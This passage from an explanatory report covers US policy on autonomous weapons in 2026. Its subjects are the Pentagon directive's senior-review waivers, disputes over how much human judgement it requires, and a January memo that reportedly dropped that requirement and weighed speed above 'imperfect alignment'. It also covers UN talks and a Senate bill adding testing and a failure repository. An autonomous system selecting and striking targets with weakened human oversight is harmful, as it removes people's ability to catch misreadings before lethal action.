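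Some weapons do not need the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend a manned base against incoming objects when time is short. A Patriot battery would probably qualify. These weapons must still meet the testing requirements. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in urgent cases. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and explain its reasons.

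The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but people dispute how much human involvement that means. A Defense Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". The directive's text is looser than this description. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person may assess the environment and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. In that case, most of the human judgement comes before launch, when a preview may be much of the information the person has.

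### Changes in 2026

President Trump's NSPM-11, issued on 5 June 2026, ordered an update to the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the department has since issued it. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about a revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

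Human Rights Watch writes in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement, though the official's later statement to NOTUS suggests that the department still considered the directive in force. Basumallik and colleagues quote the memo as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A department that takes this view has less reason to delay a mission over untested conditions.

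An annual review would matter more for plan previews if the directive clearly covered planning software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that it should. Its proposed definition of an autonomous weapon system includes software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drone or munition that strikes. CSIS also recommends systematic analysis after missions to learn where the military's autonomous systems fail.

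International rules are less settled. A United Nations group of government experts adopted its report on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report sets out elements of a possible agreement but leaves open whether that agreement would be binding. The agreed text was not yet public when The Express Tribune covered the announcement in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

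The US Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write the directive's review process into law and add testing criteria. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's request for the same year would cut by two-thirds the budget of the office responsible for much of that testing. The draft largely follows a bill, published by Senator Coons's office (2026), that would sort systems by the level of human judgement needed to limit the risk to life. Sorting them this way is a step towards stricter approval for more dangerous systems, although one system can take both reversible and irreversible actions.

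The committee's draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets. If each entry included the preview the operator approved, analysts could count how many misreadings were visible in the previews and begin to estimate r.
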